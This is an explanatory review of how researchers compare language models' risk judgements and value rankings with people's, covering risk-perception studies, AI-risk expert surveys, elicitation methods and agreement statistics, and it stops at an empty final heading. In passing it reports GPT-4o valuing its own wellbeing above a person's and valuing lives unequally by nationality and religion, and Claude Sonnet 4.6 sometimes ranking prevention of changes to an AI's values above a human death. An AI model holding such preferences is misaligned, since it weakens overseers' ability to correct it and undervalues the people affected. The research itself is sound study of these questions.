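# Do AI systems judge risks and priorities as people do? Evidence, measurement and use in policy

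## What is being compared: estimates, attitudes and priorities

A language model is an AI system that learns from large amounts of text and answers written questions. People now ask language models ("models" for short) questions they might once have asked an adviser or a committee, such as how likely a danger is and how bad it would be, which values should take priority when they conflict, and who should get help first. Researchers have begun to compare the models' answers with people's. An answer can match people's and still be incorrect, because a whole population can be wrong and a model can make the same mistake. The comparison depends on what kind of judgement the question calls for and which people the model is compared with.

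### How a model comes to give opinions

A model acquires its opinions through training rather than having developers write them in line by line. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes such systems in its post on the *persona selection model* as "grown", in contrast to ordinary software. In pretraining, the first phase, the model learns to predict what comes next in a vast amount of mostly human writing. This includes engineers' reports, insurers' tables and angry letters to newspapers, and to predict each of them well the model has to pick up something of the writer's outlook. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that a model at this stage can simulate many different characters, and that later training draws out and refines one of them, the "Assistant" that users meet. They present this as a theory of why models behave as they do. The later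 training uses people's preferences between answers, or written principles for good answers, and part of it aims directly at traits, values and manner. The *RLHF Book*'s lecture *An Introduction to Character Training* calls this work largely unexplored in the public literature as of mid-2026, so an outsider can rarely tell whether a given opinion comes from what many people wrote or from what one company preferred.

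A model can also give different answers to the same question. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of text, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. A single answer is therefore one sample from the answers the model could give.

### Three judgements about one flood

A river town's hydrologists might put the chance of a serious flood at 1% a year and the damage at £40 million. Over a thirty-year mortgage, the chance of at least one such flood is about 26%. These figures are a risk estimate, meaning a judgement of how likely a harm is, how severe it would be, or both. The estimate can be wrong, and river records can provide evidence for or against it.

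Now suppose that everyone in the town accepts the figures, and a developer asks to build on the meadow beside the river. How much flood risk the town should accept is a matter of risk attitude. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, set out a simple formula from the psychology of choice that keeps attitude apart from estimate:

willingness to pay for X = V(X) − b × R(X)

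Here V is the return a person expects from option X, R is the risk the person perceives in it, and b is the person's risk attitude, the weight they give risk relative to return. Suppose two residents both expect a return of 10 from the meadow scheme and perceive a risk of 4. The one with b = 1 values it at 6 and votes for it, while the one with b = 3 values it at −2 and votes against it. A third resident, who has b = 1 and expects the same return but perceives a risk of 12, also values it at −2 and votes against it. The two "no" votes have different causes, and only a separate question about the size of the risk would distinguish them. The same problem arises when comparing one person's choices across different areas of life. Fox-Glassman and Weber report earlier work in which people took more risk in some areas than in others because they perceived the risks differently, which is consistent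 with each person having a single underlying risk attitude.

The council has money for either a flood wall or a clinic. To choose, it needs a priority ranking, an ordering of what should come first, and two councillors who share both the estimate and the attitude can still disagree about that ranking. The best evidence for this comes from *Priorities for Preventive Action*, in which the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman asked 3,000 Americans to compare 100 life-threatening risks in pairs. Respondents knew roughly which risks kill more people, with a correlation of 0.82 between perceived and actual deaths (1 would be a perfect match). Yet they gave terrorism the third-highest priority while placing it 51st for deadliness, near bicycle accidents and tornadoes. They ranked only child abuse as more unfair to its victims, and only nuclear war as a risk the government had a greater duty to protect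 people from. Across all 100 risks, these two kinds of value judgement explained more of the variation in priorities than perceived harm did, and the pattern held across political parties and levels of education.

Friedman allows that people may give such reasons to defend policies they favour on other grounds. Even so, his result makes it unsafe to treat a priority as a belief about numbers. The councillor may put the wall first because she thinks that flood victims did nothing to bring it on themselves, or that no household can build a flood wall alone, even if she doesn't think that floods will kill more people than the lack of a clinic.

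Loose wording hides the differences between estimates, attitudes and priorities. Friedman notes that about half of Americans tell pollsters they worry about a family member dying in a terrorist attack, yet most also call an attack unlikely in the short run. If a researcher asks a model how "concerned" it is about flooding, the researcher can't tell from the number it gives which of the three is being measured.

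### Dread, unfamiliarity and the meaning of "risk"

People do not all mean the same thing by "risk" either. In *How safe is safe enough?*, Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1978) asked members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon, and their husbands, to rate the risk or benefit of 30 activities and technologies, including vaccinations, handguns and nuclear power. Participants also scored each one on nine characteristics, such as whether people face the risk voluntarily, whether it kills at once or years later, and whether it kills one person at a time or many together. Several of these characteristics were correlated, and two underlying factors could summarize most of them. The first, dread, is high for hazards that are catastrophic, probably fatal and instinctively frightening. The second, unfamiliarity (which the researchers called "unknown risk"), is high for hazards that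 are new, delayed in their effects and poorly understood. Explaining perceived risk by having people rate hazards on many scales is called the psychometric paradigm.

In the flood town, a river that rises every few springs and an upstream dam that might fail could have the same expected death toll. The psychometric findings suggest the dam would frighten people more.

Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein's *Rating the Risks* (1979) compared lay people's risk ratings with those of experts. Technical estimates of annual deaths existed for 25 of the 30 items. The experts' ratings followed those estimates so closely that the experts seemed to equate risk with annual deaths. Lay ratings followed the estimates only moderately. Lay people ranked nuclear power much higher in risk than the experts did, and X-rays, surgery and swimming lower.

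The experts' and lay groups' risk ratings differed largely because they were answering different questions, not because the public had its facts wrong. The two sides gave similar scores on the nine characteristics, and the experts, too, rated nuclear power as dreaded, involuntary and potentially catastrophic. But these qualities were unrelated to the experts' risk ratings. For the League members and a group of students, dread and lethality, together with their own estimates of deaths in normal and disastrous years, predicted the risk ratings almost perfectly.

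This defence of lay judgement has limits. Almost 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power if the coming year were a disastrous one, and over a quarter expected 100,000. The official Reactor Safety Study of the time put the worst credible accident at 3,300 prompt deaths, with a chance of about one in two million in a given year. That study could have been mistaken, and its figure leaves out later deaths, but the disagreement is about facts, not definitions. *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) also found that people overestimate the frequency of rare causes of death and underestimate that of common ones. This is compatible with Friedman's high correlation, since people can rank dangers roughly correctly while badly misjudging their size. Direct evidence that experts are more accurate was thin for a long time. *An empirical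 test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgments* (Wright, Bolger and Rowe, 2002) found just one earlier test, with 15 experts of mixed background.

Lay groups can rank the same risk differently. In *Rating the Risks*, League members and students placed nuclear power first among the 30 hazards, while members of the Active Club, another lay group, placed it eighth. But when Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the 1978 study in 2013 with 83 Americans recruited online, they found practically the same overall lay ordering, with dread now counting for more. Their participants were told to consider the risk of dying, and still gave nuclear power a higher average score (64) than smoking (56) or motor vehicles (50).

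Newer data complicate the two-factor picture and are more directly relevant to language models. In *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024) collected ratings of 1,004 sources of risk. The nine classic characteristics explained about 82% of the variation in average perceived risk. A single dread-like dimension accounted for most of this, and the second dimension mattered little more than the third, fourth or fifth. Word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that capture how words are used in ordinary text, also predicted the ratings, and even an early, simple kind explained about 72% of the variation. Much of the public's sense of danger can therefore be predicted from the way people write, and it would be surprising if a language model trained on such writing picked up none of it.

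### Experts and public on the future of AI

AI itself is now one of the hazards on which experts and the public differ. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) compared 1,100 members of the German public with 119 academic AI experts, most of whom worked in Germany. Each participant rated 15 scenarios, drawn at random from a set of 71, for likelihood, personal risk, benefit and overall value. Each scenario was one line about what AI might do within ten years, such as drive cars or divide society.

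| Average rating, on a scale from −100 to +100 | AI experts | German public |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood within ten years | 25.2 | 12.7 |
| Personal risk | 19.3 | 34.7 |
| Benefit | 15.3 | −5.2 |
| Overall value | −4.0 | −19.7 |

The experts expected more to happen than the public did, and saw less risk and more use in it. Brauner and colleagues then calculated how strongly each group's risk and benefit ratings predicted its judgement of overall value. Benefit had a similar weight in both groups (0.62 for experts, 0.70 for the public), but risk had a lower weight among experts (0.20) than among the public (0.36). Benefit counted about 3.2 times as much as risk for the experts and about twice as much for the public.

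In terms of the flood town example, the two groups differ in their estimate of the risk and also in something close to b, the weight they give it, so correcting one side's facts would leave part of the gap. The parallel is loose, because the researchers inferred the weights from patterns in the ratings and did not ask anyone how much risk they would accept. The differences between the groups were also small compared with the variation within them. The ratings were quick reactions to one-line scenarios, which are closer to feelings than to considered assessments.

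The experts and the public agreed more than their averages suggest. Scenarios that the experts valued highly tended to be valued highly by the public too (a correlation of 0.86), so much of the disagreement is a level gap, a consistent difference in how high two judges rate the same items. The experts sometimes saw more risk than the public did, as with AI dividing society (58 against 47), though they saw far less in self-driving cars (−11 against 36).

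Another expert panel gives a darker impression. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 specialists from 37 countries about 24 risks in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in this case with three rounds, in which panel members give anonymous ratings and reasons, see what the others wrote, and may revise their answers. For each risk within their own field, members divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic (for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses). If organisations and governments added no further AI-specific safeguards, the panel's average probability of catastrophe by 2030 was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. With practical, cost-effective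 safeguards, that figure fell to 12%, and no risk fell below 5%. Saeri and colleagues describe these numbers as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies.

The panel agreed much less on what to worry about most. Each member could choose three of the 24 risks as top concerns, so if they had chosen at random, each risk would have drawn 12.5% of the panel. The most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, drew 26.8%, followed by concentration of power at 23.5% and large-scale disinformation at 22.1%. Risks also ranked differently by concern than by expected severity. Overreliance on AI, for example, came eighth by concern but twentieth by severity. Part of that mismatch may come from the design, since members rated severity only within their own field but could choose their concerns from the whole list. It may also be the pattern that Friedman found among voters, in which people weigh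 things that a scale of harm leaves out.

Some of the panel's disagreements would remain even with perfect information. Saeri and colleagues regard disputes over who is exposed to a risk as mostly factual, which means better evidence could settle them. Disputes over who bears responsibility are mostly about norms, such as whether blame should extend up the supply chain to the firms that provide computing power.

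Both panels consist of AI experts, yet the first sees less risk in AI than the public does, while the second gives most of the risks on its list at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophe. These results can't be compared directly, because the first panel rated personal risk on a sliding scale and the second estimated the chance of worldwide catastrophe within five years. Recruitment also matters. Brauner and colleagues approached academic AI researchers, while Saeri and colleagues sought people who work on AI's harms, and they acknowledge that those who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than their peers. They add that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate prediction) do.

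A model's answer about AI risk could therefore be close to the answers of one of these groups and far from those of another, and a researcher could truthfully report either result as a comparison with human judgement. In the flood town, the comparison could be with the hydrologists, the insurers, the council or the families beside the river. Anyone who claims that a model judges as people do has to name the reference group, the people whose judgements serve as the comparison. Measuring agreement cannot by itself determine which group the model should agree with.

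## How a ranking is drawn out of a model

Elicitation is the procedure for finding out a model's priorities so that they can be compared with those of the hydrologists or the families beside the river. It covers the question, its format and the number of repetitions. Suppose the town council asks a model which of three projects to fund first: a flood wall, a clinic or repairs to the old bridge. The council can ask in several ways, and they don't always give the same ranking.

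### Ratings, choices and full rankings

The simplest way is to ask the model to score each project out of 100. This takes only one question per project, and it can show that all three projects are poor, which comparing them with each other cannot. But a score of 70 has no fixed meaning. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) note in *LLMs Contain Multitudes* that models struggle to apply an absolute scale consistently, which is one reason researchers have turned to comparing items in pairs.

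In a forced choice, the model sees two projects and has to pick one. It doesn't have to apply a score such as 70 consistently, but this method takes many more questions, since 100 projects make 4,950 pairs and 500 make 124,750. A single choice also doesn't show how strong the preference is, because the model may give the same answer whether it favours a project slightly or overwhelmingly. Researchers therefore repeat the question and count the answers. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) measures the preference more directly, using the probability that the model assigns to each option's label. This also shows how much probability falls on replies other than the options offered.

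The council could instead ask the model to rank the whole list at once. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, similarly asked GPT-5.5 to rank seven versions of a statement, shown in random order, to check their test materials. A full ranking is quick to get, but it always looks consistent, even if the model would put the wall above the clinic, the clinic above the bridge and the bridge above the wall when asked about pairs.

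The format can change the result even when the material stays the same. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to judge 600 pairs of cover letters for technology jobs. The letters in each pair differed in cultural tone, such as individualist versus collectivist. On three of the six cultural dimensions, the models' preferences differed significantly depending on whether they rated the letters separately or compared them. Asking for reasons before the rating also shifted the results on three dimensions, by larger amounts.

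### From pairwise choices to one scale

To turn a pile of pairwise choices into a ranking, researchers usually fit a statistical model that gives each item a number. The Bradley-Terry model gives each item i a strength s_i, and the strengths determine how often one item should beat another:

P(i beats j) = s_i / (s_i + s_j)

Suppose the flood wall (A) beats the clinic (B) in 75% of runs, and the clinic beats the bridge (C) in 60%. Only the ratios between strengths matter, so we can set the bridge's strength to 1. The clinic's strength is then 60/40 = 1.5. The wall's strength is 75/25 = 3 times the clinic's, or 4.5. The formula then predicts that the wall should beat the bridge in 4.5/(4.5 + 1), or 82%, of runs, although nobody has compared the two directly.

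The council can test that prediction by asking the model. If the model chooses the wall about 80% of the time, three strengths describe its choices well. If it chooses the wall only half the time, no set of strengths can reproduce all three results, and a single ranking misdescribes its choices. With more items, software searches for the strengths that make the observed choices most probable.

The *CAIS AI Values Dashboard*, from the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety, uses this method to rank prominent people, companies and countries by the choices of 2026 models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The Center converts the strengths to the Elo scale used in chess, on which the flood wall would score 191 points above the clinic, and the clinic 70 above the bridge. These scores are only relative, so a model that considered all three projects a waste of money could produce the same ones.

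### The order of the options

The 75% in this example may be an average that hides an effect of the order in which the question lists the projects. Suppose the flood wall beats the clinic in 90% of runs when it is listed first, but in only 60% when it is listed second. A researcher who always lists the wall first would give it a strength of 13.5 and expect it to beat the bridge 93% of the time. One who always lists it second would get 2.25 and 69%. The wall wins either way, but in a closer contest, a project that wins 70% of runs when listed first and 40% when listed second would rank above or below its rival depending on the order.

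Asking in both orders and averaging the results brings the figure back to 75%. Averaging is one modelling choice, and another is to assume that being listed first multiplies an option's strength by a fixed factor. That factor is about 2.4 here, and removing it gives the wall a win rate of 79%.

Averaging can also make different behaviours look alike. A model that always picks the first option scores 50%, and so does one that chooses at random. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* treats an even split between the labels as indifference only when the model has no bias towards the first option. Researchers need to ask further questions to tell whether a model that always answers "A" is indifferent or is ignoring the content.

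### Utility Engineering and the price of a life

The best-known attempt to put a model's values on one scale is *Utility Engineering*, by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025). They drew up 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and presented them in pairs to 23 models. They asked each model which of the two implied states of the world it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". In most experiments they asked each question ten times, and they swapped the order of the options. Testing all 124,750 pairs would have taken too many queries, so their software repeatedly selected pairs that the model seemed to value about equally or that included outcomes it had rarely compared.

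They then fitted a Thurstonian model, a relative of Bradley-Terry in which each outcome has a bell curve of possible values instead of one fixed strength. The centre of the curve, μ, is the outcome's utility, and its variance, σ², reflects how erratic the choices about it are:

P(x beats y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which turns a gap into a probability. If two utilities are 1 apart and each variance is 0.5, the outcome with the higher utility should be chosen 84% of the time. If each variance is 2, the same gap gives only 69%.

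Any set of choices has some best-fitting scale, so finding one is little evidence that a model's preferences are coherent. Mazeika and colleagues first looked for cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle. They also fitted the scale to some of the comparisons and used it to predict others, and the predictions were more accurate for larger models. Standard decision theory requires the utility of a gamble to equal the average utility of its possible prizes, weighted by their probabilities, and larger models came closer to this. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models have value systems "in a meaningful sense", and that these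 become more coherent as models grow larger.

What drew most attention was the exchange rates. For each kind of good, such as lives saved in a given country, the researchers fitted a curve relating utility to the number N:

U(N) = a ln(N) + b

An exchange rate is the ratio of two quantities that have equal utility. When two countries' curves have the same slope a, the ratio is e raised to the power of (the difference in b)/a. With a slope of 1, a difference in b of 2.3 makes one life in the first country worth about ten in the second. If the difference is half as large, the rate falls to about three. Modest changes in the fitted utilities therefore produce large changes in the exchange rate.

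For GPT-4o, about ten American lives had the same utility as one Japanese life, and about ten Christian lives the same as one atheist's. The model also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues point out that GPT-4o may deny any such preference if asked directly. The pseudonymous blogger Arctotherium repeated the exercise with newer models in *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated* and reported that only Grok 4 Fast came close to treating people equally across race and sex. The rerun used a similar method, so it has the same weaknesses.

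One weakness is that the question asks which state of the world is preferable without saying that choosing one group means letting the other die. A model could reasonably read it as asking which piece of news is better. News that someone in a desert town has survived a flood is good for the survivor, but it also implies that the desert has begun to flood. Part of a gap between countries could come from such implications rather than from how the model values the people.

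Mazeika and colleagues accounted for the order of the options by averaging over both orders. When GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever came first. It consistently chose the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. The researchers read "always A" as a way of expressing indifference when the format offers no other. Averaging made the fitted scales predict choices better across many models, which is good evidence for doing it. But some of these forced choices reflected an option's letter rather than its content.

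### A neutral option

Khan and colleagues tested what happens when a model can decline to choose. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives from the 11 countries in the exchange-rate analysis, using two answer scales. On a four-point scale with no midpoint, the model favoured some countries over others, much as Mazeika and colleagues had found. On a five-point scale that included "no preference", it chose the midpoint in every comparison, so all 11 countries scored exactly 0.50. Khan and colleagues conclude that the model largely constructs such answers in response to the format, and that they do not reveal stable preferences.

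The experiment shows that the inequality depends on forcing the model to choose. It does not show that GPT-4o values all lives equally, because a model trained to avoid offensive comparisons would also choose the midpoint. The neutral answer is the relevant one when the model is writing about the worth of human lives. But if a dispatcher uses the model to decide which of two flooded villages gets the only helicopter, there is no midpoint, and a slight preference could determine which one gets it.

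A ranking does not always disappear when models are allowed to decline to choose. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) examines which types of source a model trusts when two sources conflict. When 13 models could also reply that the question "can't be answered", most still answered in the majority of cases, and 11 of the 13 ranked the source types exactly as they had under forced choice. The credibility of sources is a less sensitive subject than the worth of lives, and developers have probably trained models less heavily to stay neutral about it.

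### Wording, task and the 2026 models

The evidence on whether wording matters seems contradictory. Mazeika and colleagues translated their questions into six other languages, introduced typing errors, rephrased the request, relabelled the options and placed the question within software logs. For both GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the model's utilities remained highly correlated across these versions. Khan and colleagues used 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They found that reversing the answer scale, or asking for the number of an answer instead of its text, often moved models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries.

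Part of the explanation is that the two teams varied different things. Rewording seems to affect pairwise choices less than it affects answers on survey scales. Trhlik and colleagues varied the task the model is doing when it chooses, which neither team had done. They had five models choose between 50 outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task. Each model made 122,500 choices and could reason before each one. In a companion experiment on attitudes to countries, Llama 3.3 70B's preferences changed significantly in 10% of tests when the researchers only reworded the question, and in 37% when they changed the task.

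The broad order of the outcomes stayed similar across tasks, with an average correlation of 0.96 between the rankings from any two tasks. A high correlation was likely, because the list ran from nuclear war to a cure for Alzheimer's disease, and almost any sensible judge would agree about the extremes. But about 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks. Among the outcomes about human lives, Qwen3's rankings for its two most different tasks correlated at only 0.42. Of the five models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to the task. When it was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing a death in six of seven world regions. When it was writing a news article or a Reddit post, or had no task, it did not do so for any region.

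Exchange rates were less stable. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the smallest, and the amount of money equivalent to a life nearly doubled. Trhlik and colleagues calculated each rate as the ratio of two utilities, with "no change" as zero, so an outcome with a utility near zero can make the rate swing enormously. This makes the median the safer figure. They did not use Mazeika and colleagues' logarithmic curves, so this is not a direct retest of the ten-to-one result for GPT-4o, but it does make it hard to regard any such number as a fixed property of a model.

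Two other studies from 2026 test coherence without relying on how well a scale fits. Ajayi and colleagues reasoned that a model which prefers a flood wall to a clinic should also prefer a better flood wall to the same clinic. They built 100 "ladders" of seven statements, each more desirable than the last, and compared every statement with 30 fixed alternatives. A model passed if its rate of choosing the ladder statement over a given alternative never fell as the statement improved. GPT-5.4 passed 41.3% of the time, and 58.6% when it could reason first. The smaller GPT-5.4 mini did better, at 54.1% and 74.3%, which counts against the claim that coherence simply grows with model size. The test is strict, since each rate came from 20 answers and a single changed answer could cause a failure.

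Numerical answers can also be inconsistent. If a model estimates that a traveller would pay £120 for one hotel and £90 for another, it should also estimate that the traveller would pay £30 to swap the second for the first. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested six models on this kind of arithmetic with flights, apartments and hotels, and found large and persistent inconsistencies. The models were judging what another person would want, which is closer to an adviser's work than choosing between kayaks and asteroids is.

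Mazeika and colleagues' central measurement has replicated on newer models. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities for seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, and predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then told each model that if its essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. AI judges that were not told the prize preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Simply asking the models to try harder raised the corresponding figure to 76.8%, so the models could do better work and the judges could detect it.

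That result weakens the idea that fitted utilities are goals the models pursue. The rankings can still be relevant to advice, where the model's output is itself a choice between options. Zhou and Ackerman cite an earlier study in which models' advice on donations followed their elicited preferences.

The evidence supports only a narrower claim, that within a fixed format a model's choices are orderly enough to predict its other choices, and that large differences in its ranking tend to persist when the task changes. The town council could put some trust in a finding that the model ranks the flood wall far above the bridge, if that finding holds in the setting where the council will use the model, but it should not trust an exact ratio, such as one wall being worth 2.4 clinics.

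### Checks for a sound elicitation

Anyone who reports a model's ranking should ask each question equally often with the options in each order and publish the two win rates separately. The average alone can't distinguish indifference from a tendency to pick the same letter. They should also reword the question, although Trhlik and colleagues' evidence suggests that rewording is not enough. At least one version should resemble the real task, such as drafting a memo to the council, because a bare question is also a context that can affect the answer.

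The test should also let the model abstain. *Mind the Gap* (2026) adds "equal" and "depends" to the two actions in a moral dilemma, leaves those answers out of the ranking and reports separately how often they occur. Readers need that figure because a ranking built from the few cases where a model chose an action is a poor guide to the rest. The Center for AI Safety drops refusals from its dashboard's scores, which will exaggerate a model's favouritism if it mostly refuses to choose between countries it treats as equals.

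Repeating a comparison shows how much of the result could be due to chance. If the flood wall's true win rate is 75%, ten independent runs give an estimate with a standard error of about 14 percentage points, and a hundred runs reduce it to about 4. The Center runs each pair only once in each order for each question. That is enough for a ranking pooled over thousands of pairs, but not for a claim about any single pair. Repetition can't correct a misleading question, and it adds little at a temperature of zero, where the software chooses the most probable text nearly every time.

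Finally, the report has to record the exact model version and its settings. Mazeika and colleagues tested the June 2024 version of "Claude 3.5 Sonnet", while Khan and colleagues tested the October 2024 version, which has the same name. The settings should include whether the model could reason before answering, because that alone changed GPT-5.4's pass rate on the ladder test by 17 percentage points.

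## How agreement is measured, and how a high score can mislead

Suppose the town council has a sound set of ratings from the model and wants to know how well they agree with the residents' ratings. Researchers report agreement with half a dozen common statistics, which measure different things, so a model can score perfectly on one and poorly on another.

In this example, the residents and the model score each of five local risks out of 10. The last column shows the model's scores after the flood and the bridge change places.

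| Risk | Residents' average | Model | Model after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| River flood | 9 | 6 | 4 |
| Dam failure | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Bridge collapse | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| Heatwave | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Power cut | 5 | 2 | 2 |

### Order

Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau both measure rank agreement, the degree to which two judges put the same items in the same order. To find rho, turn each judge's ratings into ranks and take the difference d between the two ranks of each item. With n items and no ties:

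ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Tau compares the items in pairs. C is the number of pairs that the judges put in the same order, and D is the number they put in opposite orders:

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Both statistics run from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for an identical one. The residents and the model rank the five risks identically, so rho and tau are both 1. After the swap, the flood and the bridge are each two ranks out of place. The squared differences add up to 8, so rho falls to 1 − 48/120 = 0.6. Seven of the ten pairs keep their order and three reverse, so tau falls to 0.4. The same mistake gives two different scores, so a rho from one study is not comparable with a tau from another.

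Neither score depends on where in the list the mistake falls. If the model had swapped the bridge and the power cut instead, rho would still be 0.6 and tau 0.4. But to a council with money for only one project, a mistake at the top of the list matters more than one at the bottom.

An unspecified "correlation" in a study is usually Pearson's r, which uses the ratings themselves instead of ranks. It measures how closely a plot of the model's ratings against the residents' follows a straight line. In this example, r is 1 before the swap and 0.6 after.

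### Level

The model rates every risk 3 points lower than the residents do, and none of these correlations shows it. The simplest measure of a level gap is the mean difference, the residents' average minus the model's:

mean difference = x̄ − ȳ = 7 − 4 = 3

Errors in opposite directions cancel out in the mean difference. A model that reversed the residents' ratings, giving the risks 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, would have a mean difference of zero. Its mean absolute error, which averages the sizes of the errors and ignores their signs, would be 2.4.

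Lin's concordance coefficient combines order and level in one number. It equals 1 only if the two judges give identical ratings:

ρ_c = 2s_xy / (s_x² + s_y² + (x̄ − ȳ)²)

Here s_xy is the covariance, which is large when the two sets of ratings rise and fall together, and s_x² and s_y² are the variances. In the example all three equal 2 (dividing by n), so Lin's coefficient is 4/(2 + 2 + 9) = 4/13, or about 0.31. The 9 is the square of the difference between the means, and without it the result would be 1. The coefficient also falls when a model exaggerates the differences between risks. If the model rated the risks 10, 8.5, 7, 5.5 and 4, its ranking would match people's exactly and the means would be equal, but the coefficient would be 0.92.

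The intraclass correlation does a similar job by dividing up the variation in the ratings:

ICC = σ²_items / (σ²_items + σ²_judges + σ²_error)

The three terms are the variation between risks, the variation between judges' average levels, and the remaining variation. For the first set of model ratings they are 2.5, 4.5 and 0, which gives an intraclass correlation of 0.36 in the "absolute agreement" version. The "consistency" version leaves out the judges' term and gives 1, so if a paper reports only "the intraclass correlation", its score may ignore differences between judges' average levels.

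### Decisions and short lists

A level gap matters when a rating triggers something. If the council acts on every risk rated 6 or more, the residents' ratings lead it to act on four risks and the model's on one. Cohen's kappa measures agreement between such categories and corrects it for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

The residents and the model agree on two of the five risks, since both act on the flood and leave the power cut, so the observed agreement p_o is 0.4. The residents act on 80% of the risks and the model on 20%. If both decided at random in those proportions, they would agree with probability p_e = 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. Kappa is therefore 0.08/0.68, or about 0.12, even though the model ranks the risks in the same order as the residents.

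If the council only wants a short list, it can use the Jaccard overlap between two top-k lists A and B, which is the number of items on both lists divided by the number on either:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

After the swap, the residents' top two are the flood and the dam, and the model's are the bridge and the dam. The lists share one of three distinct items, so the overlap is 1/3. The overlap is 1 for the top three and 0 for the top one. Someone who chooses k, the number of top items compared, after seeing the data can therefore report complete agreement or none.

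| Measure | Model | Model after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman's rho | 1 | 0.6 |
| Kendall's tau | 1 | 0.4 |
| Mean difference | 3 | 3 |
| Lin's coefficient | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Cohen's kappa (act at 6 or more) | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Jaccard overlap, top two | 1 | 0.33 |

Kappa stays the same after the swap, although the one risk the model would act on changes from the flood to the bridge.

The right measure depends on how the council will use the ratings. If it funds items from the top of a ranked list until the money runs out, AI ratings that are all 3 points below people's do no harm, because the order is the same. The council can also correct such a gap by adding 3 to every rating, provided it has enough human ratings to know that the gap is constant, but this won't fix ratings that put the items in the wrong order.

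### The 0.95 correlation of 2023

The best-known agreement score in this field dates from July 2023 and comes from *Can AI language models replace human participants?* by Dillion, Tandon and colleagues. They took 464 moral scenarios, such as stealing a parking space or saving someone from an oncoming car, from five published papers. After giving text-davinci-003 (a version of GPT-3.5) 16 other scenarios as examples, they had it rate all 464. Its ratings correlated with people's average ratings at 0.95. The researchers called this "just one anecdote" and warned that models are better at approximating average judgements than at capturing variation.

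A wide range of items makes a correlation like this easier to reach. Suppose people rate three bad acts −4, −3 and −2 and three good acts 2, 3 and 4, while a model rates every bad act −4 and every good act 4. The correlation is 0.96, even though the model has only sorted good from bad and would rate a lie the same as a murder.

Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a later study by Matthew Grizzard and colleagues in the journal *Scientific Reports*. The team compared text-davinci-003's and GPT-4o's ratings of 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations with the average ratings of 940 people. The models' ratings correlated highly with people's, but there were clear gaps in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral actions higher than people did and bad actions lower. One model used only nine distinct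 scores and the other used 16, while the human averages took 57 different values.

The difference in the number of distinct scores is partly due to averaging. The mean of many people's ratings can fall between whole numbers, but one person answering in whole numbers on a nine-point scale can give only nine different scores. Even so, if a model gives two situations the same score, that score can't help anyone decide which is worse.

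The same kind of exaggeration appears in *Moral Machine* dilemmas, which ask whom a self-driving car should spare. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* reports each preference as an effect size, which is how much an attribute changes the chance that a character is spared. For sparing humans over animals, and larger groups over smaller ones, the effect was above 0.9 in GPT-4 models and 0.6 in people. For a character's gender, it was 0.4 in the models and 0.1 in people. A test that compared only the direction of each preference would count all three as agreement.

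Correlation and error can give different rankings of which models are closest to people. In *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected ratings of 144 moral scenarios, on a scale from −4 to 4, from 727 people who matched the US population in age, gender and ethnicity. Of the four models they tested, GPT-5 had the highest correlation with the human averages, at 0.97, but its mean squared error was 1.00, against 0.57 for Qwen-3-32B. In a second dataset, on family values in 32 countries, GPT-4.1 had a higher correlation with national averages than Llama 3.3 70B (0.60 against 0.50) but also a larger squared error (0.43 against 0.34). Anyone choosing between those two models would first have to decide whether it matters more to match the order of the national averages or their level.

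### Familiar and unfamiliar items

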